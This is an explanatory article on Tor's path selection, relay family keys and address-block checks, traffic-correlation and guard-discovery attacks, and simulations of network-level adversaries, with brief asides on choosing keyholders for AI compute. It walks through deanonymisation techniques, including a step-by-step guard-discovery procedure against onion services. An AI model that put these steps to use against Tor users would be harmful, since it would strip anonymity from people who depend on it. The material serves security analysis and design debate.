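# Tor relay families, path selection and adversaries that control whole networks or countries: lessons for choosing AI keyholders

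## How a Tor circuit hides its user, and who can undo it

Tor is a network for anonymous communication over the Internet. People use it to visit websites without revealing their address to the site or revealing the site to their Internet provider. The Tor Project, a nonprofit, maintains the software, but relays, which are servers run mostly by volunteers, forward the traffic. In May 2026 there were about 10,000 relays serving about 3 million users a day, according to *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

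Tor sends traffic through a chain of relays, usually three, so that no single operator learns both who the user is and which site they are visiting. One relay would hide the user's address from the site, but its operator would know both and could record or sell that information.

### Building the circuit

The user's Tor software, called the client, first downloads a signed list of running relays published by a few servers called directory authorities. It picks three relays from the list and joins them into a circuit. The client connects directly only to the first relay, the guard. The last relay, the exit, connects to the destination. The middle relay passes traffic between the guard and the exit so that they have no direct contact.

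Under the rules in the Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*, the client picks the exit first, because not every exit accepts every kind of traffic, then the guard, then the middle. It may not use the same relay twice in a circuit, or two relays that share a declared operator or a large block of addresses. Within those limits it picks relays at random, with odds roughly proportional to their bandwidth, because picking evenly would overload slow relays and leave fast ones underused.

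Next the client builds the circuit one relay at a time. It agrees on a secret key with the guard, asks the guard to extend the circuit to the middle relay, agrees on a second key there, and then repeats the step for the exit. The Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor* explains that each message then travels in a fixed-size packet called a cell, under one layer of encryption per relay. The guard removes the outer layer and finds only an instruction to pass the cell on. The middle relay removes the next layer, and the exit removes the last and finds the destination. Each relay adds a layer to replies on the way back, and the client removes all three.

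The guard's operator can see the user's address and the exit's operator can see the site, but neither can see both. The middle relay's operator sees only the guard and the exit. The client usually discards a circuit after about ten minutes and builds another.

### Matching the two ends

Encryption hides what the cells contain, but not when they pass or how many there are. Loading a web page produces a short request, a burst of data, perhaps a pause and then another burst. The same pattern appears between the website and the exit and, a moment later, between the guard and the user. Someone who records the traffic in both places can match the patterns and conclude that this user visited that site. This attack, called traffic correlation, works without breaking the encryption or having access to the middle relay.

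Tor's designers have never claimed to stop traffic correlation. Older anonymous email systems obscured timing by holding messages back and shuffling them, sometimes for hours, which is too slow for web browsing. The Tor Project's *Traffic correlation using netflows*, a blog post about a 2014 study, says that the design offers no protection against an attacker who measures traffic at both ends, and that its security depends entirely on making that position hard to reach. The post cites 2007 work in which Steven Murdoch got confident matches by sampling one packet in 2,000 on each side.

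How well an attacker can match traffic depends on what they already know. If the police suspect one person of running one website and watch both, they have only a few traffic flows to compare (a flow is the sequence of packets seen at one side for one connection), and researchers broadly agree that this is easy. Sorting through everybody's traffic is much harder, because the number of possible pairs grows far faster than the number of true ones. *DeepCorr* (2018), a neural network for the task, found close to 80% of the matching pairs from the first 300 packets of each flow, while wrongly matching one in 1,000 unrelated pairs. Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker with relays at both ends who sees 13,889 flows on the guard side and 36,300 on the exit side. That makes about 504 million possible pairs, of which 352 are real. At *DeepCorr*'s rates, the attacker would get some 280 true matches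 mixed in with about half a million false ones.

Newer methods do better, though not perfectly. Hong and colleagues score theirs by combining the share of true pairs it finds with the share of its reported pairs that are true, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.96 in the conventional test and 0.53 when true pairs were as rare as in the simulation. Despite the drop, the attack still works, because random guessing would score less than one in a million in that setting. The attacker doesn't need clean recordings either. *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for observers who miss packets and see many flows with no partner. Under heavy noise, it found up to 60% more true matches than earlier methods.

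An attacker who runs relays can also link the two ends of a circuit without statistical analysis. In a tagging attack, a hostile relay at one end alters a cell in a pattern that a hostile relay at the other end recognises and reverses. If the second relay is honest, the cell becomes unreadable, the circuit fails, and the client tries again, perhaps until it picks two hostile relays. *Counter Galois Onion* (nickm, 2025), a post on the Tor Project's blog, announced a new encryption scheme meant to prevent this by making any altered cell, and every cell after it, unreadable. The scheme does not change the timing of traffic, so ordinary correlation still works.

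Anyone who sees both ends of a circuit can try to match the traffic, and usually succeeds against a known suspect. Most research on Tor's routing pessimistically counts a circuit as lost once one party can observe both ends. Such a circuit is called "exposed" below.

### The networks between the relays

An adversary can also see the ends of a circuit without running relays. Traffic from the user to the guard crosses several companies' networks, and each of them can watch it pass.

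The Internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems (ASes), which are networks each run by a single organisation, such as an Internet provider, a hosting company or a university. ASes find routes to one another with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each AS announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour that passes the announcement on adds its own AS number to the front, so the announcement lists the networks it has passed through. Traffic to those addresses crosses the same networks in reverse order.

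*Location Diversity in Anonymity Networks* (Feamster and Dingledine, 2004) gives an example from a real routing table. Traffic for an address at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went through the provider Savvis, then through Level 3, a large carrier, and then into the university's own network. The router had a second route available but did not use it. Such choices depend more on business than on distance, since an AS would rather send traffic through a customer, who pays it, than through a provider it must pay. Neither the user nor the Tor client controls the route, because the client only picks the relays and BGP determines how traffic travels between them.

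A three-relay circuit has four hops of this kind. The two that matter most are from the user to the guard and from the exit to the destination. If the same AS carries traffic on both, its operator can try to match the two flows without running a relay, even if all three relays are honest, separately owned and in different countries. Such overlap is plausible because long-distance traffic passes through relatively few large carriers. *Who Carries Tor?* (Wang and Cho, 2026) describes a small, persistent set of ASes that carry a disproportionate share of Tor's traffic.

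Many ASes also hand traffic to one another at facilities called Internet exchange points (IXPs). An IXP's operator can see the traffic that passes between its members, so two hops that share no AS may still share an exchange. Some operators run many exchanges; *Users Get Routed* (Johnson, Wacek and colleagues, 2013) notes, for example, that in 2013 the company Equinix had 19 in 17 metropolitan areas. The paper treats companies and states as adversaries that may control a collection of ASes and IXPs at once.

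### The baseline risk

*Towards an Analysis of Onion Routing Security* (Syverson, Tsudik and colleagues, 2000) gives the simplest answer to how likely an adversary is to get both ends of a circuit. The paper predates Tor and analyses onion routing, the design from which Tor descends.

Let an adversary control c of the n relays, and let the client choose at random. The chance that the first relay is hostile is c/n. The chance that the last one is hostile is also c/n. If the two choices have nothing to do with each other, the chance of both is the product:

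(c/n) × (c/n) = (c/n)²

The calculation leaves out the middle relay because controlling it adds little. With 300 hostile relays out of 3,000, c/n is 10%, and the adversary can expose (c/n)², or 1%, of circuits. (The exact figure is 0.997%, because Tor never uses a relay twice in one circuit.) Squaring makes Tor's design attractive because an adversary with a small share of the network can expose a much smaller share of its circuits. With 1% of the relays, it can expose only one circuit in 10,000.

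Three thousand relays was about the size of Tor in 2013. On 14 November 2026 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, a public statistics page, counted 10,176, and 300 hostile relays among those would expose fewer than one circuit in 1,000. But counting relays is misleading, because clients favour fast ones. Three hundred slow machines might see almost nothing, and a few dozen fast ones a good deal. The better formula, which Johnson and colleagues found to hold roughly in their simulations, uses shares of the traffic:

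exposed circuits ≈ (adversary's share of guard selections) × (adversary's share of exit selections)

An adversary exposes more circuits by putting its capacity into guards and exits. On the November 2026 dashboard, guards had 438 gigabits per second of capacity and exits had 352, out of 1,292 for the whole network. If capacity is a rough stand-in for the chance of selection, an adversary with a tenth of the guard capacity and a tenth of the exit capacity would expose 1% of circuits. That takes 79 gigabits per second, about 6% of the network's capacity, whereas exposing the same share took 10% of the relays in the simple formula. The same capacity used only for middle relays would expose no circuits.

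### Why clients keep their guards

The 1% risk is for one circuit, and people build many. If a client chose a new guard and a new exit each time, its chance of at least one exposed circuit after C circuits would be 1 − (1 − F)^C, where F is the risk per circuit. The Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* opens with this argument. With F at 1%, the chance would reach 63% after 100 circuits, or about 17 hours of use at ten minutes a circuit. Anybody who used Tor regularly would almost certainly be exposed eventually.

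Tor's remedy is for each user to keep the same guard. If the adversary gets 10% of guard selections, 90% of users get an honest guard, and no hostile relay sees where their traffic enters as long as they keep it. The other 10% are worse off than before, because if a tenth of the exits are also hostile, one in ten of their circuits is exposed.

| Circuits built | New guard each time: users exposed at least once | One fixed guard: users exposed at least once |
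|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% |

Under either policy the adversary exposes 1% of all circuits on average, but the policies differ in who bears the risk. Tor's designers judged it better for a few users to lose a lot than for nearly everybody to lose something. That choice is sensible where a single exposure can be ruinous, as it can for a dissident or a journalist's source.

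Clients do replace their guards over time, however. The Tor Project's *Appendices* to the specification suggest a guard lifetime of 120 days, with three preferred guards on file and one of them carrying the traffic. (The same page describes all its suggested values as arbitrary.) In the example above, a user who goes through three guards in a year has a 27% chance of using at least one hostile guard. Guards changed faster in 2013, when clients used three at a time and replaced each after 30 to 60 days. Johnson and colleagues simulated one well-funded adversary under those rules and found that a typical user took 50 to 60 days to pick the adversary's guard, but less than two and a half days to pick its exit. Tor has since slowed the guard step further because it was the one that delayed the adversary most.

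Keeping the same guard does not protect a user from their own Internet provider. The provider carries the user's traffic into every circuit, whichever guard the client picks, so it only has to observe the other end to link the user to the destination.

### What the formula takes for granted

Multiplying c/n by c/n is valid only if relays are compromised independently, so that a hostile guard doesn't change the odds of a hostile exit. Syverson and colleagues explicitly assumed random routes and random compromises. They also assumed that every link carried constant, padded traffic, which let them ignore outside observers. Tor's traffic rises and falls with use, so observers on the underlying networks matter again.

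Suppose that each relay has a 10% chance of being hostile. If these risks are independent, the chance that a given guard and exit are both hostile is 1%. Now suppose that one company hosts all the relays, and that the 10% risk comes from a court order that would force the company to record everything. Each relay's risk is still 10%, but the same order would compromise both the guard and the exit, so the chance of losing both is also 10%, ten times higher than in the independent case. A common cause is an event or authority, such as this court order, that compromises several nominally separate parties at once.

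The same assumption matters when a use of AI compute needs approval from several keyholders, people or bodies who each hold a cryptographic key. If two keyholders each have a 10% chance of being coerced, the chance that both are coerced is 1% when the threats to them are unrelated, but up to 10% when one government can reach them both.

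## Tor's family and subnet rules, and the case for relaxing them

A Tor client cannot know who could coerce a relay's operator or record its traffic. As a rough substitute, it checks whether relays share an operator or an address block. These checks take little computation because the client uses directory data it has already downloaded, but they have side effects. In April 2018, Tor's developers called a meeting, titled *Proposal #291 (two guards) IRC meeting Wed Apr 18, 17:00 UTC* (2018), and the first item on the agenda was whether to abandon the checks. The question is still open.

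### Choosing three relays under the rules

The client chooses the exit first, checking the user's request against each exit operator's policy on which addresses and ports the relay will connect to. Often the client has only a site's name and does not yet know its numerical address. The Tor Project explains that the client then picks an exit that might accept the connection. Next it chooses a guard, normally the one it already keeps, and finally a middle relay. All three need a label called the Fast flag, and connections likely to stay open for a long time, such as chat sessions, also need relays with the Stable flag.

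When choosing each relay, the client skips any that is already in the circuit, belongs to the same family as a relay in the circuit, or has an address in the same block as one. A family is a set of relays whose operator has declared that they belong together. An IPv4 block is a /16, which contains the 65,536 addresses that share their first two numbers, such as 198.51.0.0 to 198.51.255.255. An IPv6 block is a /32, which contains the addresses that share the first 32 of their 128 bits. The client avoids choosing two relays from the same block because neighbouring addresses often belong to one network, whose owner could watch both relays.

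Take an imaginary network of five relays.

| Relay | Can serve as | IPv4 address | IPv6 address | Lists as family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | guard or middle | 203.0.113.10 | none | B |
| B | exit | 198.51.100.20 | none | A |
| C | guard or middle | 198.51.7.4 | 2001:db8:1::4 | nobody |
| D | guard or middle | 192.0.2.30 | none | B |
| E | middle | 203.0.55.8 | 2001:db8:9::8 | nobody |

Five relays make ten pairs, and the client refuses four of them.

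| Refused pair | Reason |
|---|---|
| A and B | Each lists the other, so they are one family |
| B and C | Both IPv4 addresses begin with 198.51 |
| A and E | Both IPv4 addresses begin with 203.0 |
| C and E | Both IPv6 addresses begin with 2001:db8, which is the same /32 |

The client accepts B and D together because D lists B as family but B does not list D, and a listing counts only if it is mutual.

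A new client on this network has to use B, the only exit. It can't use A as its guard because A is in B's family, or C because C is in B's block, so it uses D. The same rules exclude A and C from the middle position, which leaves E. E clashes with both A and C, but neither is in the circuit. The only circuit the rules allow is therefore D–E–B. On the real network, a client nearly always has plenty of relays left to choose from.

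A client that already has A as its guard cannot combine it with B, so it must either find another exit or enter through a guard it does not normally use. Somebody can observe either choice, and most of the arguments against the rules are based on this.

### Family lists and their cost

Relay families date from 2004, according to *Happy Families*, a post on the Tor Project's blog (nickm, 2025). Operators declared them with a setting called MyFamily, by listing in each relay's configuration all the other relays under the same management. Two relays counted as family only if each listed the other.

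Requiring both relays to list each other as family prevents a simple attack. If one-sided claims counted, an attacker could run an exit that listed every honest relay as family. A client that picked this exit would have to refuse every honest guard and middle relay, leaving only the attacker's own relays, which the attacker had kept off the list. An attacker who controlled one end of a circuit would therefore control the other too. The attack fails under mutual listing because honest operators do not list the attacker's relays in return.

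But mutual listing produces a lot of data. In a family of N relays, each must name the N − 1 others, which makes N × (N − 1) entries, so doubling the family's size roughly quadruples the number of entries. When *Better performance and usability for the MyFamily option (v2)* (Mathewson, 2020) proposed a replacement, the largest family had about 270 relays, which comes to 72,630 entries. Every client has to download these entries because they are in the microdescriptors, the short summaries of each relay that clients use to build circuits. Family lists took up a little over 55% of that data in 2020, or 24% after compression. By May 2025, nickm put the figures at about 85% and 32%. Operators also disliked the system because adding one relay to a family meant editing the configuration of all the others.

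Eventually the biggest operators' family lists grew too long to publish. The directory authorities limit how much data a relay may publish about itself, so that nobody can flood the directory. These operators had to split their relays into several smaller families, as Alexander Hansen Færøy acknowledged in early 2026 in *Upcoming Stabilization of Tor 0.4.9.x*. Clients reading those lists mistook one operator for several, so the family check began to fail even for honest operators, starting with the largest. In April, nusenu (2026), who publishes statistics on relay operators, warned users of older Tor versions that they risked getting several relays from one operator in a single circuit.

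### Family keys

Mathewson's replacement, proposal 321, builds on an earlier one, proposal 242, and uses a signature instead of a list. The operator generates a family key and uses it to sign a short certificate for each relay, naming that relay's identity key. The relay includes the certificate in the description it sends to the directory authorities, and signs the whole description. Clients treat two relays as one family if the same family key has signed certificates for both.

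Membership still needs consent from both sides. A stranger cannot join the family without its private key, and the family's owner cannot add a stranger's relay, because that relay would have to publish the certificate itself. A family now needs only one certificate per relay. 1AEO (2026), which both runs relays and publishes network statistics, had 1,182 relays in November 2026. Full mutual listing would have required about 1.4 million entries, compared with 1,182 certificates.

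In its guide, the Tor Project tells operators to generate one key and copy it to every relay. Mathewson also described a more careful arrangement, in which the operator keeps the key offline and signs each certificate by hand. Copying is easier, but a thief who breaks into any one relay gets the family key and can add their own relays to the family. This does limited harm because the key only signs membership. The thief can't use it to read traffic or impersonate a relay, and the only effect on clients is that they won't use the thief's relays in the same circuit as the family's.

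A thief could still use the key to steer clients a little. Suppose the family gets 10% of guard selections and the thief runs an exit that claims to belong to it. Clients that pick this exit must choose a guard outside the family, which raises the chance that the thief also runs their guard by about a ninth. To shut the thief out, the operator adds a new key to every relay alongside the old one, so the relays temporarily belong to two families. After a few days, when clients have learned of the new key, the operator removes the old one.

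Tor 0.4.9.5, the first stable version with family keys, came out on 12 February 2026. The Tor Project's *Stable release 0.4.9.5* forecast that microdescriptor downloads would shrink by about 80% once the network had migrated. According to 1AEO's *Happy Families migration status dashboard* (2026), the migration had to happen in stages. The directory authorities upgraded first, and then at least seven of the nine had to support a new format for the list they sign. After that, relays could publish certificates that clients would see. Operators had to maintain both systems until clients had widely upgraded and the old family lists could be removed.

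Not everybody waited. When support for the previous series, 0.4.8, ended at the start of June, Koppen, in *PSA*, a notice to relay operators, counted 1,598 relays still running it, with about 19% of the network's advertised bandwidth. Clients on 0.4.8 could read only the old lists. That same week nusenu removed MyFamily from relayor, a popular tool for configuring relays, and announced it in *relayor v26.2.0 is released* (2026). Sebastian Hahn, who helps run the directory authorities, objected that this silently broke security for older clients that still worked. He preferred to make such clients stop working altogether, so that their users would notice. nusenu replied that Tor's published policy called 0.4.8 unsupported, and added a note advising operators to delay the upgrade if their relays spanned more than one address block. (An operator inside one block has less to lose, since the address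 check already keeps the relays apart. One such operator had dropped MyFamily back in February.)

The Tor Project later did roughly what Hahn preferred. *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* (ahf, 2026) set 1 September as the date after which the old series would no longer work on the network, so that the family lists could be removed from the directory. In early September, Koppen reported that bridges, which are unlisted entry relays, were already excluded if they still ran 0.4.8. Ordinary relays would follow once one more directory authority adopted the new minimum version. By November, 897 of 1AEO's relays declared their family by key alone, and the other 285 used both systems.

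### Operators and providers that pass both checks

Family keys make it easier for honest operators to declare their relays, but declaring them is still voluntary. Someone who wants to see both ends of a circuit can leave their relays undeclared and rent servers in different address blocks. nusenu used to publish a list of operators who could do this. Operators were listed if clients sometimes chose their relays as guards and sometimes as exits, they had not declared their family properly, and their relays were in more than one /16. Undeclared groups with far more relays than the average hobbyist runs have repeatedly turned up on the network.

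Family declarations are also useful outside path selection. nickm points out that they let the Tor Project's staff see how much of the network each operator runs, and let honest operators show that they are not hiding anything. When other operators declare their relays, an undeclared group looks suspicious if somebody uncovers it. But suspicion only matters if somebody acts on it, and nusenu complained in 2026 that the directory authorities had never taken action against relays without a proper family configuration.

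The address check misses some related relays and rejects some unrelated ones. A large hosting company may own addresses scattered across many /16 blocks, so two relays in its data centres can look unrelated even though the same staff can tap both and the same court order covers both. A /16 block also has 65,536 addresses, enough for 256 networks of 256 addresses each, so clients refuse some pairs of relays whose owners are unrelated.

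In *Protecting Tor Circuit path selection from correlation attacks by an autonomous system* (2018), Nathaniel Suchy suggested that clients refuse to use two relays in the same autonomous system (AS). The developer teor answered that clients would first need authenticated data on which AS each relay belongs to, or their security would depend on whoever supplied the data. teor was more critical of country data, which tends to confuse a machine's location with the place where the data centre's owner is legally based. The subnet rule doesn't depend on a data supplier, because clients can compare two relays' addresses themselves.

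Anyone choosing keyholders for AI compute would face the same difficulty. Asking candidates to disclose a shared employer or funder reveals those ties only if they answer truthfully. Different postal addresses are weak evidence that the same people couldn't compel more than one candidate.

### How a refusal gives away the guard

Another objection to the rules is that they can help an attacker identify a client's guard. A client refuses certain relays because of its guard, so an attacker who observes which relays it refuses can work out which guard it has. This is called guard discovery. The attacker can then break into the guard, coerce its operator or watch its connection, and ignore the thousands of other relays.

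*Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti* (Perry, 2025), Tor proposal 354, lists six ways this can happen. Arti is the Tor Project's rewrite of its software in the programming language Rust. The older version, written in C, is called C Tor.

One of the six concerns onion services, which are websites and other services that people can reach only through Tor and whose location is secret. To talk to one, a client picks any relay as a meeting place, called the rendezvous point, and tells the service to build a circuit to it. The client therefore chooses where the service's circuit ends, and can choose again as often as it likes. Suppose that a service has a single guard and applies the rules strictly. An attacker could proceed like this:

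1. The attacker connects to the service about 10,000 times, naming a different relay as the rendezvous point each time.
2. The service cannot build a circuit to its own guard, to a relay in its guard's family or to a relay in its guard's address block. Those connections fail.
3. Other connections fail by accident. If 5% do, the attacker has about 500 innocent relays mixed in with the real clashes, and tries all the failures again. About 25 innocent relays fail twice, and about one fails three times.
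4. The relays that still fail have a family or a block in common, and the service's guard is among them.

The search takes little more than 10,500 connections. Giving the service a spare guard prevents the failures but creates a different leak. Whenever the attacker names a relay that conflicts with the usual guard, the service connects through the spare, and anyone watching the service's Internet connection sees it contact an unfamiliar address at that moment.

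Another of Perry's cases affects ordinary web users who log in to the same site for months. The site's owner can see which exit each visit comes from and can link the visits by account name. A client with only one guard never uses an exit from that guard's family or block, so those exits never appear in the account's history.

The larger the family's share of exit selections, the sooner a site can notice the gap. If the family's relays account for 5% of exit selections, a client free to use them would have about a 1 in 28,500 chance of missing them on 200 circuits in a row. A site that had recorded 200 visits, each over a fresh circuit, could therefore be fairly sure that the user's guard belongs to that family or shares a block with its relays. If the family accounts for only 0.1% of exit selections, the site would need about 4,600 visits before the probability of such a gap occurring by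 chance fell to 1%. The leak is serious for users whose guard belongs to a big operator that also runs exits, and negligible for most others.

Perry argues that leaks like these make traffic correlation easier, which is the attack the rules were supposed to prevent. An attacker who knows the guard and can choose when the target builds a circuit has only a few pairs of flows to compare, so false matches are no longer much of an obstacle.

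Perry also argues that malicious operators evade the rules by not declaring a family and by spreading their relays over several blocks. Internet providers can watch a block, but they see individual circuits less clearly than relays do, because a client sends several circuits through one encrypted connection to its guard. Attackers therefore have good reason to run relays. Perry adds that every successful real-world traffic analysis attack on Tor has relied on guard discovery or other extra information about the target's end, and that there is no known case of relays correlating the two ends without such help. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because recording traffic and comparing it afterwards leaves no trace on the network, so such attacks could have gone unnoticed.

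### The exemptions onion services already have

For onion services, Tor's developers accepted much of this argument years ago. Guard discovery was a worse problem there, regardless of families, because anybody can make a service build circuits. An attacker who runs some relays can keep connecting until the service picks one of them for the position next to its guard. If the attacker has 1% of the network and the service picks a fresh relay every time, the chance of success after m connections is 1 − 0.99^m, which passes 50% at the 69th connection.

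*Proposal 292* (Kadianakis and Perry, 2018) slowed the attack by having the service keep its second and third relays, called vanguards, for a while too. A service holds four relays for the second position, each for up to 45 days, and six for the third, each for up to 48 hours. The same attacker would then need almost 16 days for an even chance of getting into the third position. That would reveal only a relay in the second position, and the attacker would still have to break into it or coerce its operator to find the guard.

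Such small sets work poorly with the family and address checks. If all four second-position relays shared a family with the rendezvous point, the service could not build a circuit. The Tor Project's *Path Construction* therefore disables many of the restrictions for onion service circuits. One circuit may contain several relays from the same family or /16, in any positions. A guard may also serve as the rendezvous point, as an introduction point (a relay through which clients first contact the service) or as one of the directories that store the service's contact details. Otherwise an attacker could name every guard as the rendezvous point and see which one made the service change its behaviour. A guard may also take the position just before any of these, because an attacker could otherwise notice that it never appeared there.

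### Perry's replacement rules

Proposal 354 would extend the relaxed treatment to all circuits in Arti, with one simple procedure in place of C Tor's exemptions, which developers added piecemeal as bugs and attacks came up. For an ordinary circuit the client would work as follows:

1. Choose the exit without regard to families or address blocks.
2. Choose the guard without regard to them either.
3. Choose a middle relay that shares neither a family nor a block with the exit.
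4. Discard the circuit if the same relay appears twice in a row, or twice with only one relay in between.

Tor has an extra rule for conflux, a feature that splits one user's traffic between two circuits ending at the same exit. The two circuits must use different guards, unless one of the client's guards is the chosen exit. In that case both circuits use the other guard, because adding a third would reveal the exit to anyone watching the client's connection.

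On the five-relay network, a client that keeps A as its guard could now use B as its exit, even though one operator runs both. It still couldn't use C as the middle relay, because C is in B's block, but it could use D or E. E is allowed even though it shares a block with A, because the client checks the middle relay only against the exit. The client never has to change its guard or avoid an exit, so neither the website nor the user's Internet provider learns anything from its choices.

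The remaining benefit is protection against an operator whom Perry calls "honest-but-curious", who doesn't want to attack users but keeps too many logs. Neighbouring relays use a shared number to identify each circuit on their connection. If one operator ran all three relays and logged these numbers, anyone who obtained the logs could follow a circuit from the user to the site without guessing. If the middle relay is independent, the guard's log ends there and the exit's log begins there, so someone holding both would have to match them by time and volume. This is difficult if the logs are coarse, but much less so if they record the timing of every cell, which is the information a correlation attack needs.

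Perry would even allow the same relay near both ends of the longer circuits that onion services use. Perry reasons that an attacker with one relay in both places can do nothing that the attacker could not do with two undeclared relays that share information. Refusing to repeat the relay would only force a change of guard and leak information.

### The reply from coercion

The rules bind only honest operators, but honest operators can have their servers seized, hacked or placed under a court order. Perry recognised this risk in 2018 in a list of seven desirable properties for Tor's guard design, quoted in teor (2018), *Proposal #291 Properties (was IRC meeting)*. The last property is that no one can force relays in the same family to correlate exit traffic. Under the present rules, a declared operator is never at both ends of an ordinary circuit and so can't be forced to correlate the traffic,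 but Proposal 354 would remove this protection.

One operator in nusenu's April 2026 list had 2.59% of exit selections and 0.21% of guard selections. While clients enforce the family check, this operator can't hold both ends of a circuit. If clients stopped checking guards against exits, it would hold both ends of about one circuit in 18,000 on average, but the risk would fall entirely on users who keep one of its guards. For them it would be one circuit in 39, and after 100 circuits, less than a day's steady use, 93% of them would have had at least one circuit exposed.

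Weighed against the leaks, this makes a strong case for relaxing the rules for onion services and a less clear one for ordinary browsing. An attacker can make an onion service build as many circuits as the attack requires. A website has to wait for its users to come back, and learns something useful only about those whose guard belongs to a large mixed operator. Relaxing the rules would end this slow leak to the websites they log in to, but it would expose largely the same users directly to anyone who can coerce that operator, a single company or person.

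Some alternatives keep the rules and reduce the leaks. Tor's Proposal 291 would give each client two guards from different families and different /16 blocks, so that if an exit clashed with one guard, the client could use the other without bringing in a third. The client would have to avoid an exit only in the rare case where it shared a family with one guard and a block with the other. Otherwise, websites would learn nothing from the client's choice of exits. An attacker who chose the rendezvous point could still push an onion service from one guard to the other, though. Perry lists a similar idea among the possible alternatives, along with having bridges and guards refuse to serve as rendezvous points, but rejects both for now as more complicated than the exemptions C Tor already has. Perry expects the directory authorities to eventually stop labelling relays as both guard and exit, and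 thinks this may allow Tor to bring some restrictions back.

The proposal has met little open resistance but made slow progress. In *Proposal 354*, a message to Tor's developers, Perry invited comments until 2 April 2025, and nobody replied on the list. Six days after the deadline, Mathewson (2025) wrote in *Call for comments on proposals 346, 354, and 358* that the proposal's status would change from "Open" to "Accepted" in about a week unless there were major objections. Nobody replied to that message either. The Tor Project's *Sketch implementation for proposal 354 (relaxed restrictions) in arti* is a first attempt at the code and warns of possible corner cases and open questions. Tor's specification still listed the proposal as open in June 2026. In November, its page on path selection still required the relays in most circuits to come from different families and address blocks, with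 a note from February 2025 that the developers were revisiting the trade-off.

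## Simulations: how often one network or country sees both ends

The family and address-block checks don't cover the networks that carry traffic to the guard and from the exit. Counting how often one network sees both ends of real users' circuits would require spying on those users, so researchers have simulated it since 2004.

### Predicting the routes

The simulations share a basic method. The researchers pick a network for the user and another for the website, choose a guard and an exit as a Tor client would, and predict which networks the traffic crosses between the user and the guard and between the exit and the website. If the same network appears on both sides, the circuit counts as exposed. The researchers repeat this thousands of times and report the share of exposed circuits.

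The hard part is predicting the routes. Traceroute, the usual tool for listing the machines along a route, has to run on the computer where the route begins, and researchers control neither the relays nor the websites. Feamster and Dingledine used BGP data instead, in four steps:

1. They took a public collection of routing tables from 53 ASes. Two ASes that stand next to each other in a route must have a direct link, so the tables yield a rough map of the Internet.
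2. They looked up which AS each user, relay and website belonged to.
3. They guessed who pays whom on each link. The contracts are secret, but routes have a typical shape. Traffic climbs from customers to their providers, crosses at most one link between equals, and then descends from providers to their customers. A route that went down and then up again would make some network in the middle carry traffic between two of its own providers, and pay both of them for it.
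4. They chose the shortest route between the two ASes that fitted this pattern.

They cited earlier work suggesting that this kind of inference gets more than 80% of routes right. Several later studies use a method by Qiu and Gao, which starts from routes that appear in the tables and extends them by as few hops as possible.

The typical shape of a route also explains why the two sides of a circuit overlap. Small networks in different places rarely have a direct link, so their traffic passes through larger carriers until it reaches one that serves both. The largest are a few tier-1 providers, which can reach the whole Internet without buying service from anyone else. Two routes can easily cross the same tier-1 provider even if they have nothing else in common.

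### What happened as Tor grew

In early 2004 Tor had 35 relays. Feamster and Dingledine simulated users of American home broadband providers visiting popular American websites, along with a few sites that might interest people who want anonymity. They drew 10,000 random pairs of entry and exit relays. A single autonomous system (AS) could typically see both ends between 10% and 30% of the time, depending on the user and the site, and the AS that could do so most often was always a tier-1 provider.

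Some combinations fell far outside that range. Only 7% of relay pairs were exposed between the provider Speakeasy and Google, while all of them were exposed between AOL and CNN. One company owned the networks at both ends of the AOL–CNN connection, so no choice of relays could prevent the exposure.

The same paper found an early case of relays that shared a network but passed the address-block check. Three of Tor's relays were in Speakeasy's network, and one had an address that started with a different number from the other two.

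Exchange points do not appear in this kind of analysis, because they pass traffic between ASes without announcing routes themselves. For *Sampled Traffic Analysis by Internet-Exchange-Level Adversaries*, Murdoch and Zieliński (2007) instead asked the operators of British relays to run traceroutes. Nineteen did, which gave 9,025 routes to websites, home broadband providers and other relays. The London Internet Exchange (LINX) was on 27% of these routes, more than any single AS. The highest share for an AS was 22%, for Level 3, a tier-1 provider. Traffic entered LINX from 22 ASes and left it through 109, so choosing routes through different ASes would have done little to avoid LINX.

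These figures cover only single routes from British relays, so they do not measure how often LINX could see both ends of a circuit. Squaring 27% would not give that frequency, because a circuit's two routes are not independent. But LINX already recorded one packet in 2,048 to manage its traffic, which is about the sampling rate at which Murdoch's matching worked.

Edman and Syverson (2009), in *AS-awareness in Tor Path Selection*, tested whether the risk falls as volunteers set up relays in more places. They first repeated the 2004 experiment with the same users, sites and relays but better route prediction, and found that one AS could see both ends of 39.4% of circuits. They then compared the 33 relays of June 2004 with the roughly 1,250 of September 2008, and found that average exposure fell from 37.74% to 21.86%.

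That is a small improvement for almost fortyfold growth. For an adversary with a fixed number of relays, the formula (c/n)² predicts that such growth would cut the share of exposed circuits more than a thousandfold. A carrier's share does not shrink in this way, because many new relays start up in ASes that already host others, and traffic to a relay in an unusual place still has to cross the same large carriers. Exposure rose for six of the 48 pairs of user and site networks.

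Edman and Syverson also replaced guesses about Tor's users with data. They ran two relays for a week and counted the connections from and to each network (AS). On each side, fewer than 2% of the ASes accounted for more than half of the connections. Nearly 11% came from Deutsche Telekom alone. With users and sites in these proportions, one AS could see both ends of 17.81% of circuits built under Tor's rules.

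The address-block check could have prevented very little of this exposure. Although about 70% of relays shared an AS with a relay in a different /16, the guard and exit were in the same AS in only 113 of 15,000 simulated circuits. That is 0.75% of all circuits, or about 4% of the exposed ones. In the other exposed circuits, the exposure came from networks along the routes, which a client can't detect by comparing the relays' addresses.

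### How long a user stays safe

Johnson and colleagues asked how long it takes before a particular adversary can see both ends of at least one of a user's connections, which they called the time to first compromise. This is more practical than the share of exposed circuits, which does not tell users how long they can expect to stay anonymous. The share also counts a circuit as exposed if any AS could see both ends, as if every AS were hostile but none cooperated.

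To estimate it they wrote TorPS, the Tor Path Simulator. TorPS works through archived lists of the relays that were running at each point in the past and picks guards, exits and circuits as the Tor software of the time would have done, including the family and address-block checks. The researchers recorded 20-minute sessions of real activity and arranged them into weekly schedules for imaginary users:

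- A typical web user reads email, edits documents, visits Facebook and searches the web at set times each day, making 2,632 connections a week to 205 addresses.
- A chat user stays on one chat server during working hours, making 135 connections a week.
- A BitTorrent user shares files on weekend nights, making 6,768 connections a week to 171 addresses.

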